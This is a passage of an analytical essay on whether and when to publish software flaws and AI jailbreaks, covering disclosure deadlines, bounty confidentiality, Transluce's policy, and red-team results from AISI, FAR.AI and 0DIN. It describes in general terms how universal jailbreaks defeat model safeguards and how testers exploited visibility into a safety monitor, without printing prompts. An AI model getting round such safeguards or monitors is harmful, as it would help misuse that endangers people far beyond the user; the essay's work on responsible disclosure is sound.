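These figures cover only flaws that vendors fixed and published. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed, while the 13 firms' disclosures rose by only about 470 a month. At that pace, publishing 10,000 would take almost two years. Lbath and colleagues found low repair rates for flaws reported in bulk, which also suggests a backlog. Even at RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, outsiders would find and disclose 570 of 10,000 secret flaws within a year. Mosk has no data on when users installed the patches, so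 a flaw he counts as fixed may still be open on many machines.

### Shorter deadlines or immediate publication

Anand argues that people who find a flaw should no longer assume that only they know about it. He asks researchers to push for shorter deadlines and asks vendors to fix critical flaws at once. Faster rediscovery doesn't by itself justify publishing a flaw before there is a patch, although some people go further than Anand and conclude that secrecy has become pointless.

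A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that no attacker knows the flaw when a researcher reports it, and that an attacker who finds it does as much daily harm as all attackers would if it were public. The second assumption is close to the worst case for secrecy. Suppose too that the vendor takes 28 days to patch the flaw if the researcher publishes it at once, as in the 2010 study by Arora and colleagues, and patches it on the last day of the deadline if the researcher reports it privately. If attackers find the flaw at a constant daily rate r, the expected harm before a deadline of T days is T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r, where one day of harm from a public flaw counts as 1.

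| Chance that an attacker finds the flaw within 30 days | Published at once | 90-day deadline | 30-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 28 | 12.8 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 28 | 52.1 | 8.4 |
| 90% | 28 | 77.0 | 18.3 |

A 90-day deadline becomes worse than immediate publication when attackers have roughly a one-in-four chance of finding the flaw within a month. A 30-day deadline is still better than immediate publication when that chance is nine in ten, because users get some days in which no attacker knows about the flaw. Immediate publication does as well as a 30-day deadline only when attackers know about the flaw from the start. Faster rediscovery therefore supports the move to 30 days that Project Zero and Anthropic have announced.

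Assuming a constant rate of rediscovery makes the deadlines look somewhat better than they are. In the Chrome and Android records, most duplicate reports arrived within a month of the first, so the early days may be the most dangerous. That is a reason to patch easily found flaws in less than 30 days. The table also assumes that vendors meet the deadline. If the patch arrives on day 60, a 30-day deadline leaves the flaw public and unpatched for a month, and the total harm in the 50% row rises from 8.4 to about 38. A vendor that slow would probably also need more than 28 days to patch a flaw after immediate publication.

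So the deadline can shorten only as fast as vendors learn to repair and deliver software. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Schneier (2026) highlights an article by Melissa Hathaway that treats faster repair and delivery as a job for governments as well as vendors. She calls for national and international coordination of large-scale patching, and sustained investment in automated repair, before attackers can exploit the flaws that AI is uncovering.

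## The dispute over publishing AI jailbreaks and safeguard weaknesses

AI developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, and many add filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help these safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. Someone who finds a jailbreak has the same three choices as someone who finds a software flaw.

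But jailbreaks often endanger different people than software flaws do. A flaw in a mail program threatens the people who run it, and an early warning lets them switch it off. With a jailbreak, the attacker is the model's user, and the victims may never have used the model, so they have nothing to switch off. Some weak safeguards do hurt users directly. If a chatbot responds badly to suicidal people, they and their families can choose another one once somebody publishes the problem. Advocates of openness often have cases like this in mind, while advocates of restraint are usually thinking of weapons.

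### Legal protection for people who report flaws

Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues argued for openness in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), saying that the means of reporting flaws in general-purpose AI lag far behind those in software security. They wanted researchers to file reports in a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that developers could reproduce and rank the flaws more easily. In return, developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who keep to the rules. Because the same jailbreak can work on several companies' models, they also wanted a shared system for passing each report to everyone affected.

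This scheme extends coordinated disclosure to more kinds of flaw. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Avijit Ghosh presented a similar scheme, "coordinated flaw disclosures", as the AI counterpart of the system used for software.

The safe harbour matters because a researcher who tests a safeguard usually has to break the developer's terms of use. In a 2024 paper, Longpre and others reported that some researchers feared companies would suspend their accounts or sue them. This fear can suppress research even if companies seldom do either. The amount of research lost is impossible to count, because researchers don't report the tests they decide not to run.

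Companies' promises not to pursue people who look for security flaws don't always cover jailbreaks. In its security disclosure policy, Anthropic (2026) made this promise to people who acted in good faith and followed its rules. The policy covered websites and applications, but excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic welcomed reports of jailbreaks at a separate address, but a researcher who sent one could not safely rely on the promise. On 7 May the company closed the disclosure programme and moved security reports to its public bug bounty.

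Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten American state bills on advanced AI, four of them already law. None creates an offence for researchers, and none has a safe harbour for good-faith security research that uses an advanced model. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophes, which in most of the bills include cyberattacks. Disclose.io infers that developers with this duty will be quicker to refuse ambiguous requests from people doing authorised security work.

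Researchers who test the AI itself could suffer too, because their requests look even more like misuse than those of researchers who use AI to test other systems. Connecticut's law comes closest to a remedy. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond what the owner authorised, so an authorised test falls outside the definition. A similar rule for jailbreaks would help only researchers whom the developer had already authorised. A developer can give that authorisation in advance through a safe harbour.

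### Whether published attacks improve defences

Another argument for openness is that defenders need published attacks to learn from. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how AI researchers borrowed this argument from computer security in 2019. OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, because it feared people would use it to write fake news and reviews. A team at the University of Washington then built Grover, a model designed to write fake news. The team released the code for building Grover and, some months later, the finished model.

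Rowan Zellers of the Grover team argued, much as Hobbs and Dodd had, that malicious people could easily build such a model themselves and that defenders who understood the attack could prepare for it. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, likewise argued that researchers needed access to dangerous tools in order to guard against them. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. They showed that students with the right training could rebuild the model, but not that the people OpenAI worried about would have done so.

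In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) sets out a more careful version of the argument, then disputes how widely it applies. Researchers have to know how a system fails before they can defend it, and a defence built too early may protect against the wrong thing. Attack research can also correct exaggerated fears. A review Zhang cites found that a much-discussed way of recovering private training data was less of a threat than earlier papers had suggested.

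Zhang complains that the field rewards attacks more than defences. The evidence is that 16 reviews of AI security cited 644 papers about attacks and 518 about defences, a ratio of 1.24 to one. The ratio was 2.1 to one among papers from security conferences and journals but only 1.12 to one among those from AI venues, and some of the leading AI conferences had published more defences than attacks.

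The overall ratio of attack to defence papers depends heavily on a few reviews. Counting duplicates, the ratio across the 16 reviews is 1.40. It falls to 1.10 without a review of attacks on models whose workings the attacker can't see, which cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Leaving out a review of mathematically guaranteed defences instead raises it to 1.92. Zhang also counted the papers in three surveys of jailbreaks. Two cite more attacks than defences, by 53 to 30 and 41 to 8, while the third cites 31 defences and 25 attacks.

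Zhang's explanation of the imbalance is more convincing than the count. An attack paper only has to show that one model fails under conditions the researcher can choose. Reviewers expect a defence to work on many models, against attackers who adapt to it, without making the models less useful. A defence also loses its value once somebody breaks it, but people may keep citing an attack as a discovery about how models behave.

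Publishing attacks may still improve defences even though attack papers outnumber defence papers, because a single good defence can stop dozens of attacks. Companies also keep many of their protections private, as Zhang acknowledges, so published attacks may be improving defences that outsiders never see. The trend over time is a better reason to doubt that publication helps. If attack papers were more common only because the field was young, defence papers should have caught up as it matured, but the gap widened between 2017 and 2022. Zhang doesn't ask for fewer attack papers, and leaves open how to get more work on defences.

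### Why lessons from software may not carry over

Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI researchers could simply adopt the rules of computer security. They proposed an approach similar to Swire's, judging a publication by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and they broke each side down further.

Publishing a safeguard weakness mostly helps attackers who can exploit it but couldn't have found it themselves. It makes no difference to those who would have found it anyway or who can't use it. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Ten could find a jailbreak on their own, and 600, including those ten, could use a published one. Publication then gives 590 people a jailbreak they wouldn't otherwise have had, unless the ten would have shared what they found.

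The programmer Schneier described, who turns an attack into an easy tool, enlarges that middle group, and so does anyone who publishes a jailbreak in a form others can copy. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore objected to judging the risk by the most capable attackers alone. Many people would need the publication, though a hostile government may not.

Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. If every team reasons this way, they all publish, even when they would all have preferred restraint. Shevlane and Dafoe asked researchers to consider instead what they would want the whole field to do. That rule is sound for a field that can coordinate, but less helpful to a researcher who has good reason to think others won't follow it.

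How much publication helps defenders depends on whether a fix exists and how easily it can be distributed. Software vendors can often write a patch within weeks and deliver it over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted this with Matt Blaze's research on master keys, where the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. They thought misuse of AI would often be hard to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

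They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than with publishing in computer security. They left out the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion is not a complete argument for secrecy.

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about AI research in general, and their argument only partly fits jailbreaks. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can change a safeguard in one place and protect against misuse everywhere, as a website's owner can. But Shevlane and Dafoe also distinguish weaknesses built into the fundamentals of a system from those that a superficial change would remove. If jailbreaks exploit something basic about how models work, delivering a fix quickly is of little use. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a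 worse case because their developers can't recall or patch the copies already released. The evidence on this is covered in the section "Which software findings hold for AI safeguards".

### Bounties that require confidentiality

Some developers pay for jailbreaks on condition that the finder keeps them secret. In July OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biological risks into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Researchers apply to join, and everyone OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement, whether or not they win a reward. For the earlier round, which opened in April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* said the agreement covered all prompts, model responses, findings and communications.

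This condition is easier to defend because the subject is biological weapons. Very few people could protect themselves against such a weapon by reading about a jailbreak, and one successful misuse could do enormous harm. The public, like the administrators in Culp's argument, needs the fix more than the details.

But an agreement this broad covers much more than the dangerous details. Participants can't tell the public how many jailbreaks people found or how long OpenAI took to respond. They also can't warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Longpre and colleagues wanted to share reports across companies because models can have weaknesses in common. If OpenAI is slow to fix a flaw, the finder can't threaten to publish it. A company that pays $50,000 for a jailbreak presumably wants to fix it, but outsiders can't verify that.

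Anthropic's closed security policy, which applied to ordinary security flaws, was less restrictive. It asked researchers not to disclose a flaw until they had written notice from the company, but it affirmed their right to publish and asked only to coordinate the timing. It also promised never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

Anthropic has run separate bounties for jailbreaks. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system Anthropic had not yet released, and its *Voluntary Commitments* lists a programme for flaws in its classifiers, the filters that screen for harmful content. Secrecy does the public little harm while a system is unreleased, because nobody outside the test can misuse it, but the harm grows once the system is in use.

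### Transluce's two sets of rules

Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, adopted a compromise on 27 August 2026. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates flaws that resemble software vulnerabilities from most other problems with a model's behaviour.

| | Security vulnerabilities | Behavioural flaws |
|---|---|---|
| What they include | Conventional security holes, universal jailbreaks, and the most serious weaknesses in safeguards against biological or cyber misuse | Most other problems, such as flattery, deception, hate speech and harm to users' mental health |
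| Does the developer hear first? | Generally yes | Transluce decides case by case |
| When does the public hear? | Generally within 60 days of the notice, if the system is publicly available | Transluce decides case by case |

A flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. The 60-day limit on secrecy applies whether or not a fix is ready. Transluce will extend it only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort. Transluce may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw.

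For a behavioural flaw, Transluce asks whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it while the flaw is kept secret, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. Prompt publication can be safer when it lets consumers choose a better product and gives malicious people little help. Levy's case for warning users is stronger for chatbots than it was for much of the software of 1994, because users can easily switch chatbots.

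Universal jailbreaks don't fit this scheme well. Transluce lists them as security vulnerabilities, but also requires that a vulnerability have a specific fix. Read strictly, this would move a universal jailbreak with no known fix into the other category, where developers aren't generally assured of advance notice. Transluce presumably doesn't intend to give less warning about a more dangerous problem. Its exception for hazardous information prevents the worst outcome, but classifying jailbreaks by the harm they could do would be clearer.

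Under that exception, Transluce may withhold anything that would foreseeably cause more harm than benefit, such as details that would help someone produce dangerous materials. It applies this especially to open-weight models and other systems that can't feasibly be patched. The developer may still get more detail than the public. A deadline has little purpose for an open-weight model if no patch can reach the copies people already have, because publishing the specifics wouldn't pressure anyone who could fix the problem. Transluce can still announce that the weakness exists, which may influence whether the developer releases its next model in the same way.

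Transluce may also keep some of its test inputs from everyone, including the developer, to check the repair. Suppose it has 100 inputs that defeat a safeguard and gives the developer 80. If the new version stops all 80 but only 5 of the remaining 20, the developer has blocked the examples it saw and left most of the weakness in place. Transluce could not run this check if it had published all 100.

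Under another exception, Transluce may give no advance notice to a company that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to promise the legal protection Longpre and colleagues asked for, but the lack of notice would put the company's users at risk, along with anyone else a misused model could harm. A confidentiality agreement with a developer can also override the whole policy. Transluce then undertakes only to follow the policy's spirit as far as the agreement allows ("Publishing the results of AI capability evaluations" covers such agreements).

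### Requirement 5.4 of AEF-1

Transluce designed its policy to satisfy AEF-1, a standard for independent testing of AI systems from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. As Transluce describes it, requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during independent evaluations. If that is all it requires, an evaluator could comply whether it published after 60 days or waited as long as the developer liked. The requirement would still be useful, because the developer and the public could find out in advance what an evaluator will do and notice if it departed from its policy.

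SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, describes its practices as an expansion of the AEF-1 standard. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), also takes a middle position, recommending that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default but withhold details that could enable misuse.

All these policies rely on the evaluator's judgment, so the evaluator's independence matters. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticised AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest. The AEF-1 checklist covers evaluation staff who currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not people who recently left, did consulting work or have a job offer pending. Bak-Coleman notes that a co-author of a Transluce report on mental health, which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o, had earlier consulted for OpenAI.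 That doesn't show the report was lenient. But Transluce leaves itself more discretion over whether and when to publish behavioural flaws, like those in the report, than any other kind. A stricter disclosure rule would make readers less dependent on its staff having no such ties.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of this dispute would disappear if people agreed on the facts. Most participants accept that a developer should hear first about a dangerous flaw it can fix, and few would publish instructions for a weapon. They disagree about how often developers can fix jailbreaks rather than just block particular examples, and about how long a fix takes. Transluce's 60-day limit does little harm if fixes usually arrive within that time, but if they seldom come at all, the limit mostly determines when more attackers learn of the weakness.

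They also disagree about how many malicious people would find the same jailbreaks on their own, and whether published attacks lead to defences that wouldn't otherwise exist. Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to help a large middle group of attackers, while Zellers thought attackers were already capable enough. Researchers could in principle measure all of this, as they have tried to do for software.

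Other disagreements would remain even with perfect evidence. Suppose everyone agreed that publishing a certain jailbreak would spare thousands of people minor harm by getting the developer to fix it sooner, but had a one-in-a-million chance of helping somebody start a pandemic. Some people would publish it because the likely benefit is large, and others would refuse to take any avoidable risk of a pandemic. Someone who thinks the public has a right to know how well a product's safeguards work may favour publication even when it slightly increases misuse. Transluce gives this weight by making its own freedom to publish and developers' accountability explicit aims of its policy. Shevlane and Dafoe excluded such benefits from their calculation but acknowledged that they might outweigh a loss of security.

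People also disagree over who should decide whether to publish. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement leaves the decision to the company, which knows most about its model but has a reputation to protect. Transluce's policy leaves it mainly to the evaluator, who may care more about informing the public but would not have to repair the damage if a published jailbreak helped an attacker. Longpre and colleagues wanted researchers and developers to agree on the rules before anyone finds a flaw, when neither side knows whose interests a disclosure would hurt.

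## Which software findings hold for AI safeguards

The reasoning behind the software studies mostly carries over to AI safeguards, but few of the numbers do. Much depends on whether a model is hosted (run on its developer's servers) or open-weight.

| Question | Finding for software | Does it hold for AI safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a specific fix exist? | Usually, and a good patch removes the flaw | Holds in part: developers can block a reported jailbreak, but similar ones often still work |
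| How fast does the fix reach users? | Often weeks or months after its release | Holds in part: at once for hosted models, never for copies of open-weight ones |
| Would others find the weakness unaided? | Studies before 2026 put rediscovery at roughly 6% to 13% | Unknown for any particular jailbreak |
| Does it affect rival products? | Yes, if they share code | Holds: some jailbreaks work on several developers' models |
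| Does the maker bear the cost? | Only a share of it | Holds in part: the share is probably smaller and less predictable |
| Can anyone count attacks? | Sensors miss most attacks on secret flaws | Holds in part: a host can search its own records, but outsiders can't |

### Blocking one jailbreak or a whole class

Developers can often block a jailbreak once they know about it. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released on 9 June, and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that stops this technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, while software patches seldom make things worse for honest users.

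Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for jailbreaks, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The best universal jailbreak it found let an attacker get the model to complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark despite the safeguards. After further work on the safeguards, the figure fell to zero.

After a developer blocks one jailbreak, the next may still be easy to find. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds. It found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

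The nonprofit FAR.AI is more optimistic. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated how much it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak. Finding one cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, resisted attacks costing up to an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI concluded that every weakness it had found belonged to a known class for which defences already exist.

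GPT-5.6 Sol did well in FAR.AI's test even though AISI had repeatedly broken GPT-5.6's safeguards. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI automatically recombined popular techniques, whereas AISI's experts could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see at once which requests it flagged. A developer can evidently block the well-known classes of attack and still have weaknesses that skilled people find with inside help. Ordinary attackers don't get that help, so they would take longer to succeed than AISI did.

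It can also be hard to confirm that a fix works. AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5 in six hours, but a configuration problem then kept them from checking OpenAI's fix, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

### How long known jailbreaks keep working

Early jailbreaks could circulate for months. Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreaks shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five were highly effective against the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models of the time, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. Developers have since strengthened their safeguards a great deal, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

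Newer models resist old jailbreaks better. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, tried 11 published methods on 12 models and found that the methods succeeded less often on newer models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports a similar trend from 0DIN, a company that pays for jailbreaks and tests new models against its collection. In those tests, 130 jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

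The last step in that series is less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. Hall doesn't give the size of the collection, and 0DIN keeps some of it secret for a long time. For example, it published one low-severity jailbreak of three Claude models 357 days after a researcher reported it in August 2025 (0DIN, 2026). The counts therefore show how long known jailbreaks last, whether or not they are public.

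A jailbreak can also work on models released after it was reported. 0DIN's entry for another low-severity jailbreak, reported in February 2026, lists GPT-5.6 Luna as affected, though OpenAI released that model more than four months after the report. Some of the jailbreaks that worked in FAR.AI's July test were built from material that anyone could find on public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes.

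Much of the measured decline came with new models, so an old jailbreak may remain useful as long as the developer keeps selling an older model. When Fable 5's filter blocks a request, for example, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, and 91 of 0DIN's jailbreaks had worked on that model.

### Delivering the fix

The fix for a software flaw can still take months to arrive. *Aftershock* (2026) measured this delay for flaws in the Linux kernel, which Android phones use. Google's monthly versions of the Android kernel got a fix a median of 21.5 days after Linux developers published it, and a quarter of the cases were still unpatched after 60 days. For Google's Pixel phone releases, the median was 181 days, though this is based on only eight cases.

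A hosted model has almost no patch gap, because a new filter applies to every request once the developer switches it on. The developer also doesn't release the old or new version of the filter, so attackers can't compare them to find the weakness, as they can with a software patch. They can only try requests and see which ones get through.

The host can also withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. No vendor could have done that with software already installed on millions of computers. Withdrawal is a drastic way to stop a jailbreak, but it's always available, even when the host doesn't know how to write a filter.

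Open-weight models have a more basic problem than slow delivery of fixes. People who install software generally want the patch because the flaw endangers them, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it doesn't want better safeguards and can keep using the old copy. Even a perfect new version would protect only against people who chose to install it.

### Finding the same jailbreak, or a different one

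Rediscovery matters less for jailbreaks than it seems to, because an attacker can use any jailbreak that gets the same help from the model, not just the one a researcher found. It is therefore more useful to ask how hard it is to find any jailbreak that works.

Experts have often found it easy to break AI safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said testers had spent about 5,000 hours attacking the model. SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers nevertheless claimed to have broken its safeguards within a day. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, though its experts needed more time than before for some models and kinds of request. UKTN (2025) reported an increase of about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours.

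Those results are weak evidence of how often two people find the same jailbreak. They come from specialists who were trying hard, often with more access than the public has. A novice might never find a jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol unaided but copy one easily. FAR.AI found that, for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks an attacker could find about tenfold.

If jailbreaks are abundant, the arguments for and against publishing them are both weaker, because capable attackers can easily replace one that is kept secret or fixed. Eric Rescorla raised the same doubt about software in 2004, when he asked whether finding flaws depletes the supply. The trend in AISI's tests suggests that jailbreaks are becoming scarcer for the best-defended models, so each one found in those models is more valuable to both attackers and the developer.

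### Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models

The Common Desktop Environment flaw of 2001 affected eight vendors because they had built on the same code. AI developers mostly don't share code in that way, but some jailbreaks still work on several of their models. The 0DIN entry from February 2026 lists 11 models from six developers: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, OpenAI and X. But in FAR.AI's results, attacks that broke two models failed on two others.

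As with software, a finder who publishes after only one developer has fixed a flaw may expose other developers' customers and the people who could be harmed by misuse of their models. Jailbreaks add a difficulty, because software vendors who share code can check for the faulty lines, while an AI developer usually has to try a jailbreak to learn whether its model is vulnerable. The developer therefore needs a working example from someone, and each additional recipient might leak it.

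Confidentiality agreements can make it harder to warn other affected companies. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks leave it unclear whether a finder may warn another company. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 expressly allows this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to notify every affected developer at once under a limited embargo, much as CERT/CC did in 2001. In July, researchers from several American universities took a first step by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that passes reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC.

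A jailbreak can also do less harm when other models have the same capabilities. Anthropic tried the requests in Amazon's report on other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the one demonstration exploit. An attacker with access to those models therefore gained little from jailbreaking Fable 5.

Anthropic has since built this comparison into a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers something that existing tools don't, if it works for many kinds of attack, if it takes little skill to use, and if it is easy to obtain. One that is already public gets the maximum score for being easy to obtain. Assessors can raise the final rating when no fix is likely soon. On this scale, publishing a jailbreak raises its severity rating, but only if it offers attackers something new.

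### What misuse costs the developer

An AI developer probably bears an even smaller share of the harm from misuse than a software vendor bears of the harm from flaws in its product, because customers who find the model useful have little reason to leave when a stranger misuses it.

A reported jailbreak can still occasionally do the model's developer great harm. After the US government learned of Amazon's report, it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work. If so, the penalty was far out of proportion to the danger, and it gives developers a strong reason to avoid regulators' attention, but not necessarily to fix the most harmful jailbreaks first.

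Developers have some incentives not to acknowledge a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a record of known risks could help victims prove negligence. They also note that developers have a reason to rate a jailbreak as minor, because they like to advertise models that have withstood outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers. He writes that companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity and set their own timetables for fixes.

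Independent researchers may get no answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address that xAI (now SpaceXAI) had designated for safety reports. He included evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. One ignored email doesn't show how the company treats other reports, but similar neglect drove software researchers to publish in the 1990s.

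*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted them as eligible reports. Google gave two reasons for excluding them: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and a complete fix may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense if the danger is to other customers' data, but not if the danger is that a user will get help with a weapon.

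Some developers have opened reporting channels since Piao and colleagues collected their data in 2025. Anthropic launched its programme for cyber jailbreaks after the Fable 5 suspension, and anyone can submit to it without signing a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but accepts some through private programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's more open approach to outside pressure, which would fit the finding that software vendors respond when ignoring flaws starts to hurt them.

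In Arora, Telang and Xu's economic model of deadlines, a developer that bore only a fiftieth of the harm from misuse would miss even a well-chosen deadline unless publication made the daily harm at least 50 times worse. Bad publicity or a threat from a regulator could prompt it to act much sooner, and neither requires publishing a working jailbreak.

### Whether publication leads to more misuse

The host of an AI model has a better chance of comparing misuse before and after publication than software researchers had. Every request passes through its servers, so if it keeps records, it can search them for a jailbreak it learned about later, much as Bilge and Dumitras searched stored records of downloads.

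OpenAI already estimates how often its models break particular rules. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the final reply, and used automatic labels to count violations. It predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. In a check on an older model, such predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

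Counting jailbreaks would be harder, because they are designed to avoid detection. On a set of difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of dangerous biology conversations and 80.6% of dangerous cybersecurity ones. If it also misses a fifth of real cyber misuse, the count will be too low, especially for jailbreaks that nobody has described. An attacker may also switch to another company's model or run an open-weight one at home, and the first company would have no record of that use.

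People also have to agree on what to count. Huang and colleagues point out that researchers judge success in different ways, and the same jailbreak can have very different success rates in different studies. Some researchers check only that the model didn't refuse. Huang and colleagues require a complete answer to the harmful question, though even a complete answer does no harm until somebody acts on it.

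A jailbreak's public popularity is a poor substitute for a count of how often people use it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to simulate which jailbreaks were in use on each day of 2023, and different ones dominated at different times. But the researchers assumed that novices choose jailbreaks that are popular or gaining attention, so the simulation can't test whether publication causes novices to use them.

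Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks and that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Interest in jailbreaks therefore extends beyond researchers, but these cases don't show how many of the users relied on published jailbreaks or would have managed without them. The effect of publication on misuse is therefore unknown, although hosts could learn a lot about it from records they may already have.

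### The break-even ratio for jailbreaks

The break-even ratio for software was about 0.44, so publishing at once was better only if attackers were already exploiting the secret flaw fairly heavily. The same formula works for jailbreaks, but there are no comparable measurements of how quickly developers fix them. All the waiting times for AI models in this table are assumptions.

| Case | Fixed if published | Fixed if not published | Break-even ratio | Rise in daily harm at which publication breaks even |
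|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2000–2003 | 28 days | 63 days | 0.44 | 2.25 times |
| Hosted model, slow response to private reports | 5 days | 30 days | 0.17 | 6 times |
| Hosted model, fast response to private reports | 5 days | 7 days | 0.71 | 1.4 times |
| Open-weight model | Never | Never | 1 | None |

At a ratio of 0.17, publication leaves users better off only if daily harm rises less than about sixfold. Publishing a jailbreak may easily raise it more than that. In the earlier example, ten people could find a jailbreak unaided and 600 could use a published one, so if each does the same daily harm, publication multiplies daily harm by 60. Five days of misuse by 600 people then does ten times as much harm as 30 days by ten people.

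The opposite can also happen. Suppose somebody reports a jailbreak assembled from well-known material, and 300 of those 600 people have already found it. Publication only doubles the rate of harm, while cutting its duration by five sixths. The decision depends much more on who already has the jailbreak than on whether the fix takes five days or eight.

The calculation also assumes that the fix ends the misuse. Suppose instead that a tenth of it continues because attackers adapt the jailbreak, and that the developer replaces the model after 90 days. With publication, the total harm is equal to 13.5 days at the public rate (five full days plus a tenth of the other 85). Without publication, it is equal to 36 days at the secret rate (30 full days plus a tenth of the other 60). The break-even ratio rises from 0.17 to 0.38. If half the misuse continues, it rises to 0.79, because an earlier fix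 prevents less harm when the fix is less effective.

The ratio also rises if the developer responds quickly to private reports, because the finder gains almost nothing by publishing a jailbreak at once when the developer would fix it within a week anyway. The gain could be large if the developer ignores private reports, but the finder can first threaten to publish, go to a regulator, or announce that a serious jailbreak exists without revealing it.

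### When no fix can reach the model

The break-even ratio for an open-weight model is 1 because publication can't shorten the misuse of copies that the developer can't change. Unless publication lowers the daily harm, total harm will stay the same or increase. Any benefit has to come from warning users or improving later models.

A warning helps companies that run the model in their products, because they can add a filter or switch to another model. It does little to stop someone who runs the model on a private computer to get help with a weapon.

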